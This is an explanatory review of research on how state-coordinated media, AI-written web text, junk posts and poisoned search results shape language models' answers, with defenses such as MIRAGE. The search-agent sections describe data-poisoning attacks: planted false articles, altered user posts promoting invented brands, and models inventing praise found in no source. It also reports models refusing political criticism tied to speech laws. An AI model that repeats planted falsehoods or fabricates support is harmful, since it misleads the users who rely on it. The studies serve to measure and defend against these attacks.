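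GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, which was at least as high as their rates for the other phrases. When measured for predictability, the state media phrases were harder to guess than the others. This is evidence against the explanation that the models could guess the endings because official language is so formulaic.

A model could still have learned a common slogan from a page that merely quoted it, so the team also tested three-sentence passages picked at random from widely reprinted scripted articles. The models could recite some of those too. Together these results make it very likely that the companies trained on state-coordinated text, though they don't show how much.

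### Three kinds of Chinese text

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of text:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
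- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed.

The team then gave each copy the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English. They asked the copies 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to China than the answer from a copy trained without the extra Chinese text.

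After 6,400 scripted examples, the model's answer was the more favorable one almost 80% of the time. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the total was at most 3.3 million, within the range where Slocum and colleagues' model began to accept false claims. The 80% figure measures how often the answer was more favorable, not how much more favorable it was, so small shifts in tone would count the same as reversals.

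Some of the shifts were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 examples of scripted news, the model answered that China is a democratic country. The copy trained on other state-controlled news answered that China is not an autocracy but a hybrid system, and the copy trained on ordinary web pages still answered yes.

The second set of articles works like a matched control, separating the effect of government scripts from the effect of training on Chinese news. Scripted articles had the largest effect, but all three kinds of text made the answers more favorable. Some of the shift therefore comes from training on Chinese text in general, even after the team removed the parts that closely resembled official articles.

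The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and to a lesser extent in Korean and English. The team got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect shrank when the team translated the instruction-training data into Chinese. As in most of the experiments with false documents, the added text came last, which probably increased its influence.

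### The same question in two languages

Nobody outside the companies that develop GPT and Claude can repeat that experiment on them. But if training on Chinese state media mainly affects answers in Chinese, a commercial model trained on it should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this prediction.

The team asked GPT-3.5 questions such as whether a given leader is a dictator or a given court is corrupt, once in each language. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese compared each pair of answers after translation into a single language, without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They chose the Chinese answer as more favorable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on questions about other countries.

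A larger test used 828 questions on six countries, with AI models as judges. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons with Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% with GPT-3.5, 84.0% with GPT-4o and 88.2% with Claude 3 Opus. Answers about Russia and North Korea leaned the same way for several models. Answers about the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear pattern, so the models weren't simply more polite in Chinese.

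The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions from real people. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again favored China more in Chinese. The team estimates that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a question or request about Chinese politics. About half of those asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 30% sought information or an opinion.

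A gap between languages may have causes other than state media. People who write in Chinese may describe China more warmly than people who write in English, even without government direction, and the effect of ordinary web pages on Llama 2 is consistent with that.

### Thirty-seven countries

If media control is the cause, the gap should be larger in countries with less press freedom. The sixth study compared 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. Such a country's own media are more likely to supply much of the text about its politics in that language. The team wrote 6,051 prompts about leaders, institutions and countries, and asked each in English and the local language.

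The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers favored its government compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favorable, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

This result is correlational, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, but they tested several other explanations. A model might be more positive about everything in certain languages, so they asked about the United States and China in all 37 languages. The pattern generally disappeared, although models were somewhat more favorable to China in the languages of countries with little press freedom. Comparing with Spanish or Chinese instead of English gave similar results, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. Using other measures of media freedom or other AI judges made little difference.

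These checks can't rule out every other factor that goes along with a controlled press. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online, or a different mix of people writing it.

Developers' training could also make models less critical of some governments. Osmonbekov describes a test by Meta's independent Oversight Board, which asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer countries. Two models refused none. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. A model that has learned about such laws, and learned to avoid legally risky requests, could refuse to criticize a ruler even if its training data contained no propaganda. But this wouldn't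 easily explain why answers to the same question differ by language.

The argument that state media control influences language models depends on all six studies together, and Waight and colleagues say that none is decisive alone. The Llama experiment shows that training on state media can shift a model's answers, and the recitation tests show that commercial models were probably trained on some state media. The size of the effect on those commercial models remains unknown.

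### The newer models

The *Nature* paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and by the end companies had retired most of the models in it, so the team repeated several of the studies on models from 2026. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine of these models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favorable answers about China in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the results of the comparison across countries also replicated.

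The new tests leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original tests counted them. Leaving them out affects some models more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the Chinese-English test, so its result covers only the rest. In the comparison across countries, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

A model that is biased in both languages can also show only a small gap between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favorable to China than its English answer only 59% of the time, because its English answers already praised China's political system. When *Cross-Model Audit* compared the models directly within each language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was by far the most favorable to China in both.

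*Memorization Evidence* also reports that newer and larger models completed more of the state media phrases from memory. Part of that increase may come from the method. The team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. It counted a match anywhere in the reply, so longer replies had more chances to contain one. This problem has less effect on the finding that models complete state media phrases at least as often as ordinary ones, because the team tested each model on both kinds of phrase under the same conditions.

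### Favorable is not the same as false

The main limitation for assessing factual reliability is that nobody checked whether the answers were accurate. The judges only chose the answer that reflected more positively on a country, leader or institution. Many of the questions, such as "What is your view on Xi Jinping?", have no correct answer. An answer can also become more favorable by omitting a criticism, without stating anything false.

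An answer's tone can be a poor guide to its accuracy, as one example from the Llama experiment shows. The researchers asked copies of the model whether China's local elections are fair. The copy trained on scripted news praised the elections without reservation. The copy trained on ordinary web pages described China's elections as a multi-party system with free voting, a plainer factual error than anything in the first answer. The copy trained on unscripted state news also called the elections fair, but added that the government might influence the results and had to approve the candidates.

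The percentages in these studies therefore can't be converted into an error rate. The studies do show that a government can influence the answers of models it doesn't control. Some of those answers, such as denying that China is an autocracy, are hard to defend as fact.

Waight and colleagues came closer to a factual test in a small additional study of vaccine schedules, which differ from country to country. It covered 41 schedules in more than 59 countries. The results suggest that public health agencies also influence models, especially through languages spoken mainly in one country. For vaccine schedules, this influence could make answers more accurate for local users, since the official schedule is the right answer.

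## Whether AI-written text in training data erodes factual knowledge

The Pravda network's pages are a tiny part of a monthly crawl, but AI-written pages are a large part, and most people who publish them aren't trying to deceive anyone. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes two ways this text could still harm later models. A model trained on it may forget less prominent information, and it may repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote it. These are separate problems, because a model can lose a fact even if all its training text is true.

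### How much of the web AI writes

Estimates of the share of web pages written by AI range from a tenth to a half, partly because they are based on different sets of pages. The highest comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite.

| Study | Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
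| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

Dolezal and colleagues took the earliest saved copy of each page from the Internet Archive and ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on its longest paragraph. Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 dated articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results. It counted only articles that were mostly AI-written, and their share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Pew's 35% covers only the 10–15% of pages that carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical of the rest.

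Detectors of AI-written text make few mistakes on easy cases. Graphite's three detectors flagged 1.4–1.8% of articles published before ChatGPT as AI-written, and on average each missed less than 2% of the articles that Graphite had current models write. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three detectors missed at most 1% of AI text written from a plain prompt. But they missed 10–18% when the model imitated a particular author, and 24–29% when that author was a scientist.

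If a detector flags a share *F* of pages, wrongly flags a share *a* of human-written ones and catches a share *s* of AI-written ones, the true share is

$$\frac{F-a}{s-a}.$$

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, estimating *a* from crawls made before 2022, when almost nothing was AI-written, and *s* from texts of known origin. Their main detector, a free version of Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. It caught about 73% of fully AI-written English text but only 36% of AI-written text in other languages, so the non-English estimates are much less certain.

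The correction explains little of the gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% for English-only pages. Pew used the same free detector, with a false-positive rate of about 1%, and applying the correction to Pew's 10% raises it to about 13%. The choice of pages probably matters more. Pew kept every page it sampled, while Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which made up about 42% of the archive. If all the dropped pages were human-written, including them would lower the 32.8% to roughly 19%.

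None of these figures measures how much AI-written text is false. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether false claims become more common as AI-written text increases. They had GPT-4o-mini extract up to five factual claims from each page and paid 50 people to check them. Months with more AI-written text had slightly fewer false claims, but the correlation was weak (−0.19) and could easily be due to chance. With only 33 months of data, the study could also have missed a modest increase in errors.

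AI-written text has also reached sources that developers tend to trust. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) reported that detectors set to flag 1% of older articles flagged over 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took sides on a controversial topic.

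### How rare facts drop out

Model collapse is the decline that can follow when each new model learns from the output of the one before. A developer trains the first model on human text and has it write new text. A second model learns only from that text, then writes the training text for a third. Rare facts appear less often with each round until some disappear.

This can happen even if every model copies its training text in perfect proportion. Suppose 1 in 1,000 documents contains a certain fact, and the next developer collects 1,000 of the model's documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

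$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If none of the second model's training documents contains the fact, that model can't learn it or pass it on, so the fact can't return. If the fact survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. A fact that appears in 10 of every 1,000 documents has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of disappearing in the first round.

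Errors can build up in the same way. If each model garbles 2% of the facts it passes on and nobody corrects them, about 18% will be wrong after ten rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they showed that indiscriminate training on model-written text causes "irreversible defects". In early collapse, a model loses rare information. In late collapse, its output becomes too narrow to reflect the variety of the original data.

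### Adding text instead of replacing it

In the example above, each developer throws away all the earlier text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that models avoid collapse if developers keep the old text and add the new text to it.

The same example shows why this helps. Suppose developers keep the original 1,000 documents and add 1,000 more from each new model. The document containing the rare fact stays in the collection, so a developer who misses it in one sample can still find it in the next. Even if no model repeats the fact, its share falls only to 1 in 2,000, then 1 in 3,000, and so on.

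Keeping old text also limits how far a fact's share can drift by chance. If the fact starts with a share *p* and each model writes *n* documents, the variance of its share after *m* rounds is

$$\text{replacing: } \approx m\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{adding: } < 0.65\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

When developers replace the text each round, every round adds about the same amount of drift, so the total drift keeps growing. When they add to the text instead, each new batch is a smaller share of the collection than the last, with the batch from round *i* making up 1/(*i* + 1) of it. That batch adds drift in proportion to 1/(*i* + 1)², and these terms sum to less than 0.65 however many rounds there are.

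The web is closer to the second case because many old pages stay online and developers can keep using earlier crawls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping human-written text in the training data as the standard way to prevent collapse.

However, keeping old text in the training data doesn't help with facts newer than that text. A model can learn about a 2026 local election only from recent pages, many of which are AI-written, and reputable publishers increasingly block the crawlers that collect training data. Keeping all the old text also preserves its errors, including any that earlier models introduced.

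Some theoretical work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* cites a 2024 proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that even 0.1% model-written training data can stop a model from getting better at new cases. The web passed that share by 2023, yet the best closed-book accuracy on AA-Omniscience has roughly doubled since late 2025. Chatbots have clearly not stopped improving, though better methods could be hiding some damage.

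*SynthSentry* (2026) reviews research suggesting that model collapse removes the rarest material instead of weakening everything evenly. It also describes a "fluency-versus-facts divergence", which suggests that a model could still write well after its factual knowledge had deteriorated. Questions about rare facts would therefore probably reveal collapse earlier than an average score or a check of writing quality.

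The number of models writing the text may matter too. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than relying on many. Several companies' models write the AI text on the web, and Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether different models collapse when they learn from one another.

### Junk posts and "brain rot"

Text written by people can also make a model worse. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter (now X). The junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and did not pass that engagement threshold. Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens, and all the models then received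 the same short training in following instructions.

Llama 3 8B was tested most closely.

Before the extra pretraining, the model got 77.2% of the questions right on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, when it reasoned step by step. It got 72.1% after the control posts and 57.2% after the junk posts, so about 5 of the 20 points it lost after the junk posts came from training on tweets of any kind. On a test of finding the most common words in a long text, it scored 83.7% after the control posts and 52.3% after the junk posts.

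The junk seems to have mostly damaged the model's reasoning rather than its knowledge. When the model answered the same science questions without reasoning first, junk lowered its score by only 4.6 points compared with the control, from 46.2% to 41.6%. With reasoning, the difference was 14.9 points. Xing and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by cause. After training on the junk posts, the model had skipped reasoning altogether in 84% of its failures. They did not test short-answer recall of facts, so their study provides little evidence about whether junk makes a model forget them.

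The share of junk was also extreme. When junk made up half of the posts, the science score was 69.3%, less than 3 points below the control. Xing and colleagues also tried defining junk by its content, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories. A model trained only on that junk scored 67.7%, but replacing a fifth of it with better posts raised the score to 77.6%, slightly above the 76.6% scored by that experiment's control. Ordinary text makes up far more than a fifth of a real pretraining set.

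But the damage was hard to undo. After more instruction training on up to 50,000 examples, or further pretraining on ordinary web text, the best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions.

Choosing training posts by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 points for choosing them by length alone. Xing and colleagues use this result to answer the obvious objection that bad training text is bound to produce a bad model, since popularity is not a measure of quality. Their answer is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what makes popular posts harmful. They also caution that the effect may not extend to other platforms or models.

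### Synthetic text that developers choose

Developers also have models write training text on purpose. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of good human text. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* cites an Epoch AI estimate that high-quality public text will run out between 2026 and 2032.

A developer has much more control over this text than over AI-written pages in a crawl, and can choose the model, check its output and limit how much to use. For example, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes using synthetic translations and rewrites in continued pretraining, but giving them less weight and leaving them out of the highest-quality portion of the data.

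Synthetic text can protect rare facts. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a fact, and a model rewrites that document until ten in 1,000 contain it. The chance that the next sample of 1,000 documents omits the fact then falls from 37% to about 1 in 23,000. Rewriting would multiply an error just as effectively. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of inserted false claims kept their meaning after a rewrite.

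This works only if the model has a source to rewrite, because a model writing from memory can't supply a fact it never learned. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that small models trained on a larger model's output often hallucinate and do badly on rare knowledge.

### Lost facts and learned falsehoods

A model that has lost a fact can decline to answer or guess. Its guesses will probably vary, so asking the same question several times should reveal that it is guessing.

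A model may learn an error that many AI-written pages share and give it confidently every time, so asking it the same question repeatedly won't expose the error. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written ones, but did not test whether the sites shared errors.

A model that loses facts can also add false ones to later training data. If it has lost the founding date of a village, it may invent one, and someone may publish it. The next model then learns the invented date from data that lacks the correct one.

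None of these studies compares a frontier model trained on AI-written web pages with a matched model trained without them, so they don't show that such pages have lowered any frontier model's factual accuracy. Widespread loss of older facts also looks unlikely so far, since Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages. But developers take care to keep Wikipedia in their training data, so obscure facts that first appeared online after 2022 would be a harder test.

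## What happens when search returns false pages

Search lets a chatbot answer questions about facts too new or too obscure for it to have learned in training. But a false page can also change an answer within hours of going online.

### From the query to the answer

Most experiments on false search results use search agents. An agent writes a query, gets a ranked list of results, opens some of them, and then either searches again or answers. A false page can make any of these steps go wrong.

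The query determines which pages an agent can find. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open-source research agents on 176 questions across 11 topics and found that the same pages appeared repeatedly, even though agents word their queries differently from run to run. Sites where anyone can post, mainly Reddit, supplied 17–23% of the pages retrieved, and one YouTube video appeared for 11 different questions.

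Search rankings can favor pages that nobody has vetted. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) found that in Chinese-language searches for product advice, the top result was a user-written page 52.4% of the time, about twice the share at any other rank.

The agent next chooses which results to open, and models differ greatly in this choice. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes an experiment that added true pages answering a slightly different question from the one asked. These pages appeared in the results of all 100 runs for both Tongyi DeepResearch and Gemini 3 Flash. Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs, and its accuracy fell from 69.3% to 52.0%. Gemini opened one in only 2 runs, and its accuracy fell by 3.3 points. *WildSEEK* (2026) reports that, of three leading models, GPT-5.4 retrieved the largest share of highly credible sources and Gemini 3.1 the smallest.

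After retrieving pages, the agent has to handle conflicts between the pages, and between the pages and what the model learned in training. It also has to decide when it has read enough. Most of the damage in the experiments happens at this stage.

A model can also make up support for a false claim as it writes its answer. Luo and Chen found that models recommending an invented product often added praise that appeared in none of the pages, such as saying that technical communities frequently recommend it.

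### When AI-written pages fill the results

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how bulk AI-written text affects search. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then added AI-written pages one at a time until these made up 67% of the pool. GPT-5-nano, a cheap model, wrote the new pages by combining several of the originals, much as a content farm would.

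By the end, AI-written pages filled about 80% of the top ten results, whether BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, or a language model ranked them. But the accuracy of the answers stayed about the same, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model.

The likely reason is that the AI-written pages were better sources than the ones they displaced. A judge model rated 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. Yu and colleagues still consider the result fragile because nearly all the evidence now came from one model.

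A second run of the test used AI-written pages with wrong names and numbers added deliberately. Once these pages made up at least half of the pool, they took 19–24% of the top ten places under keyword ranking, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The language model kept almost all of them out, but it may have done so without detecting the errors. GPT-5-nano had written the pages without using the originals, so they may have matched the questions less well.

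### One false article in an invented world

On the real web, it is hard to tell whether a model found an answer or remembered it. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, avoided this problem by having GPT-5 invent four worlds, with their own laws, companies and court cases. The worlds contained 15,476 articles on 77 websites, 43% of them unreliable by design. Shah and Ozgur removed any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four tries, leaving 587 questions.

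Each agent had up to 100 rounds to search or read full articles. In half of the runs, the researchers added one article at the top of the first set of results. This article gave a false answer written for the question being asked. All other articles stayed in the index.

One question asks for the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles support the right answer, $2.5 million. The false article says the figure is $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist, and calls $2.5 million a common mistake.

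Each model answered every question ten times under each condition.

| Model | Right, ordinary results | Right, false article placed first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 lost almost three quarters of its correct answers when the false article was present. It hardly searched more, making 6.61 searches and article reads per question instead of 6.45. The models' stated confidence stayed high, so calibration error and Brier scores got worse. On the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

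People using the same search tool scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. The questions were therefore answerable, but there were only 50 of them, all from one world. Participants also saw each question under both conditions, so they may have remembered some answers from the first time.

The agents had a plain prompt, though it told them to be skeptical and to compare sources. A commercial product might add separate checks. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, and better models have since replaced all six. They also didn't test a *true* article written for the question in that position. Some of the false article's effect may have come from offering a complete answer, when the true answer often had to be pieced together.

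### The same weakness in 2026 models

*DRNOISE* (July 2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks, separates some of these causes. No true document directly states the answer to any of the tasks. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. The agent has to work this out from directories, certificates and delivery records, and two separate chains of records lead to the right company. The polluted version adds one short trade review that names the wrong company.

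| Model | Right without the false page | Right with it | Correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 found at least one record supporting the truth in every task, but it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches when the false page was present, compared with 7.1 when it was absent. The number of tasks in which it collected a complete chain of records fell from 45 to 16.

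Stopping the search early explains much of the failure. When the researchers skipped the search and gave GPT-5.4 all the records at once, it got 100 of 100 tasks right without the false page and 91 with it. So the model could usually reject the false claim when it had all the evidence.

The test is also harder than searching most of the web, where someone has usually stated the right answer plainly. In another test, the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that gave the true answer directly. GPT-5.4's score with the false page present rose from 12 to 63 out of 100, but it still gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had originally solved.

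Other tests found much less damage. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, asked 13 models for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and put false material in up to three of the ten search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the product or service that the false material promoted, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%.

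These averages include several kinds of manipulation that almost never worked. When false pages agreed and cited one another, the average across models was 37.2%, and the figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 75.0%. The models also had an advantage they lacked in *DRNOISE*, since most of the results were genuine and the models already knew many real products and services.

### Invented products and altered posts

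Luo and Chen tested shopping advice by saving ten real web pages for each of 225 products, replacing the leading brand in the top three pages with an invented one, and asking 12 models what to buy. The share of answers that recommended the invented brand ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the most easily fooled model. Answers that recommended the invented brand put it first 57% of the time.

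Gemini 3 Flash did best in Luo and Chen's test and worst in the one by Chen and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was never fooled in the test by Chen and colleagues, recommended the invented brand in 49.8% of cases in Luo and Chen's. Luo and Chen gave the models a fixed set of pages in Chinese, while Chen and colleagues let them search further in English. A model's resistance in one setup is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance in another.

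The two studies also disagree about whether a page's rank in the search results matters. Luo and Chen fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time with one altered page at the top, but the same page in any lower position worked only 1–4% of the time across six open models. Chen and colleagues found that rank made no difference, but each additional source that seemed distinct did. Shah and Ozgur's result is consistent with either finding.

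Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when someone adds a short promotional remark to a page that users can edit. They simulated the edits, so no real site was changed. When the search returned the altered page, the agent's report mentioned the invented product or business 38–51% of the time. Reports mentioned an invented roadside assistance company in at least two thirds of these cases, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. In a separate test on 460 questions about health supplements, the agent recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

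These agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test commercial research agents without posting false content on the real web, but they found that user-written pages made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI's equivalent.

Recommending an invented company is also a less clear-cut error than giving a wrong date. A model can't easily distinguish an invented company from a new one if the brand is absent from its training data, and three apparently independent pages praising the brand are reasonable grounds for listing it.

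### When every page is false

In all of these tests, the agent could still find the truth somewhere in its results. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) removed that possibility. It used four sets of questions that call for long answers, such as biographies, and retrieved 20 passages for each. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the passages with small errors but kept their topic and tone. It changed a date, reversed a claim, left out an important condition or made up a detail.

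The score combines the share of an answer's claims that a separate web search supports with the number of supported claims. GPT-5-mini's average score over the four sets fell from 82.69 with clean passages to 37.69 when every passage was false. On one set, it fell from 82.18 to 36.54. The drop was largest for biographies, from 83.19 to 15.20, probably because they contain many names and dates.

GPT-5-mini averaged 70.33 without search and 54.40 with search when half of the passages were false, so searching did more harm than good at that level. If the score falls linearly between clean and half-false results, searching stops improving the score when about 22% of the passages are false.

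An agent should respond differently when every page it finds is false than when one false page appears among true ones. If only one page is false, the agent can compare sources, notice that one disagrees and look further. If it doesn't do this, its method is at fault. When every page is false, reading more of them doesn't help, and the agent can only fall back on what the model learned in training or say that it doesn't know.

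A model that retrieves false pages may notice that they contradict each other. In *MIRAGE*, such contradictions were fairly likely because GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately. Pages from a propaganda network that repeats one story would agree with each other, and in a data void they might be the only results.

### Memory against the page

Whether a model can still answer correctly when search returns false pages depends heavily on what it already knows. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a program that writes a page for each query, which let them control how many pages were false. When every page was false, GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly. HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, and the model had evidently learned many of the answers in training. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose obscure questions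 models can rarely answer from memory, scores fell almost to zero.

Luo and Chen found the same pattern across products. Models recommended made-up restaurants and other dining options in 81.7% of cases, but made-up phones and computers in 22.8%. In general, the more the models agreed on real brands when they had no pages to read, the less often the altered pages led them to recommend made-up ones.

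A simple calculation shows how memory and evidence should combine. Suppose a model's memory gives answer A a probability *m*, and *k* independent pages all say B instead. If A and B are the only possibilities and each page is right with probability *r*, the odds of A against B are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{m}{1-m}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}\right)^{k}.$$

With *m* at 90% and *r* at 80%, one contrary page lowers the probability of A to 69%. A second, independent page lowers it to 36%, so the model should change its answer. If the second page was copied from the first, it adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 69%.

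Some of language models' behavior resembles this calculation, although they don't carry it out. Chen and colleagues found that adding distinct sources had an effect but repeating the same source did not. However, pages can look independent when they aren't, and a model that reads only a few snippets is unlikely to detect this.

A page's apparent source has a limited effect on whether agents use its claims. In *DRNOISE*, when a false claim came from a trade review, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer in 84.0% of the tasks it had solved. The rate was 54.3% when the claim came from a hedged post by an anonymous forum user, and an official audit report was no more effective than the review. Rousseau and colleagues gave some agents true pages that seemed to come from notorious fake-news sites. Search-R1, an open model trained to search, used them just as readily as pages from reputable sites.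 GPT-5-mini at low effort abstained more often, with its abstention rate rising from 14.0% to 22.5%.

False pages were also harder to reject than irrelevant ones. A small open agent called SpiqaDR abstained on 38.0% of questions when every page was irrelevant, and on only 15.2% when every page was relevant but false.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Luo and Chen tested two open models with and without reasoning, and both recommended the invented brand more often with reasoning, by 18 and 9 percentage points. When a model considered the brand and rejected it, though, its reasoning was about six times as long as usual. It seems that a little reasoning makes a model more likely to accept the false evidence, and that only sustained checking leads it to reject that evidence.

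### Defenses and what they cost

The simplest defense is to instruct the model to be careful. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64–67, but these were tailored to the trick used in the test.

Luo and Chen got the opposite result when they told the models to be wary of unfamiliar brands and to give weight to claims that several sources support. Recommendations of the invented brand rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning drew the models' attention to a name they would otherwise have passed over. The advice about several sources may also have helped the invented brand, since three of the pages praised it. Unlike the agents in *DRNOISE*, these models couldn't search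 for more evidence.

*MIRAGE*, a more elaborate defense, uses a small model to compare sentences from different pages and mark whether they support or contradict each other. The system drops the sentences that fit badly with the rest and passes the remainder to the chatbot. If the remaining sentences still contradict each other too much, or come from fewer than two websites, the system discards the search results and tells the chatbot to answer from memory. The table gives GPT-5-mini's average scores.

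| Passages | Ordinary search | With *MIRAGE* |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 82.69 | 83.57 |
| Half false | 54.40 | 80.52 |
| All false | 37.69 | 73.70 |

When every passage was false, the system always discarded the results, so the model answered without search. It still scored 3.4 points higher than the ordinary version without search. Eletter and colleagues attribute this to the fallback instructions, which tell the model to avoid speculation and admit uncertainty. None of the ten earlier defenses they tested with GPT-4o-mini beat answering without search on any of the four sets, even when half of the passages were true.

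Relying on memory lowers accuracy when the page is right and the memory is wrong or missing. *MIRAGE* discarded the results for 12.8% of questions whose passages were all true. That did little harm on these four sets, where the models already knew a good deal. On questions like those in BrowseComp-Plus, a model without its search results would get almost nothing right. Eletter and colleagues also warn that false claims repeated across several sites could pass the check.

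Luo and Chen measured this trade-off more directly. One of their filters allowed a recommendation only if the model could have named the brand without reading any pages. It removed the invented brand in 95% of cases, but it also removed 68% of the legitimate recommendations. Another filter required a brand to appear in at least four of the ten pages. It removed 90% of the fakes and 63% of the genuine products, though the threshold suited the test because only three pages had been altered. Moving professionally edited pages to the top and user-written ones to the bottom removed no genuine recommendations, but it lowered the share of answers that recommended the invented brand only from 50.4% to 42.1%.

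Blocking all user-written pages stopped the manipulation that Zhang and colleagues studied, but it made the reports worse. For questions such as how to cancel a subscription, other customers' posts may be the best source.

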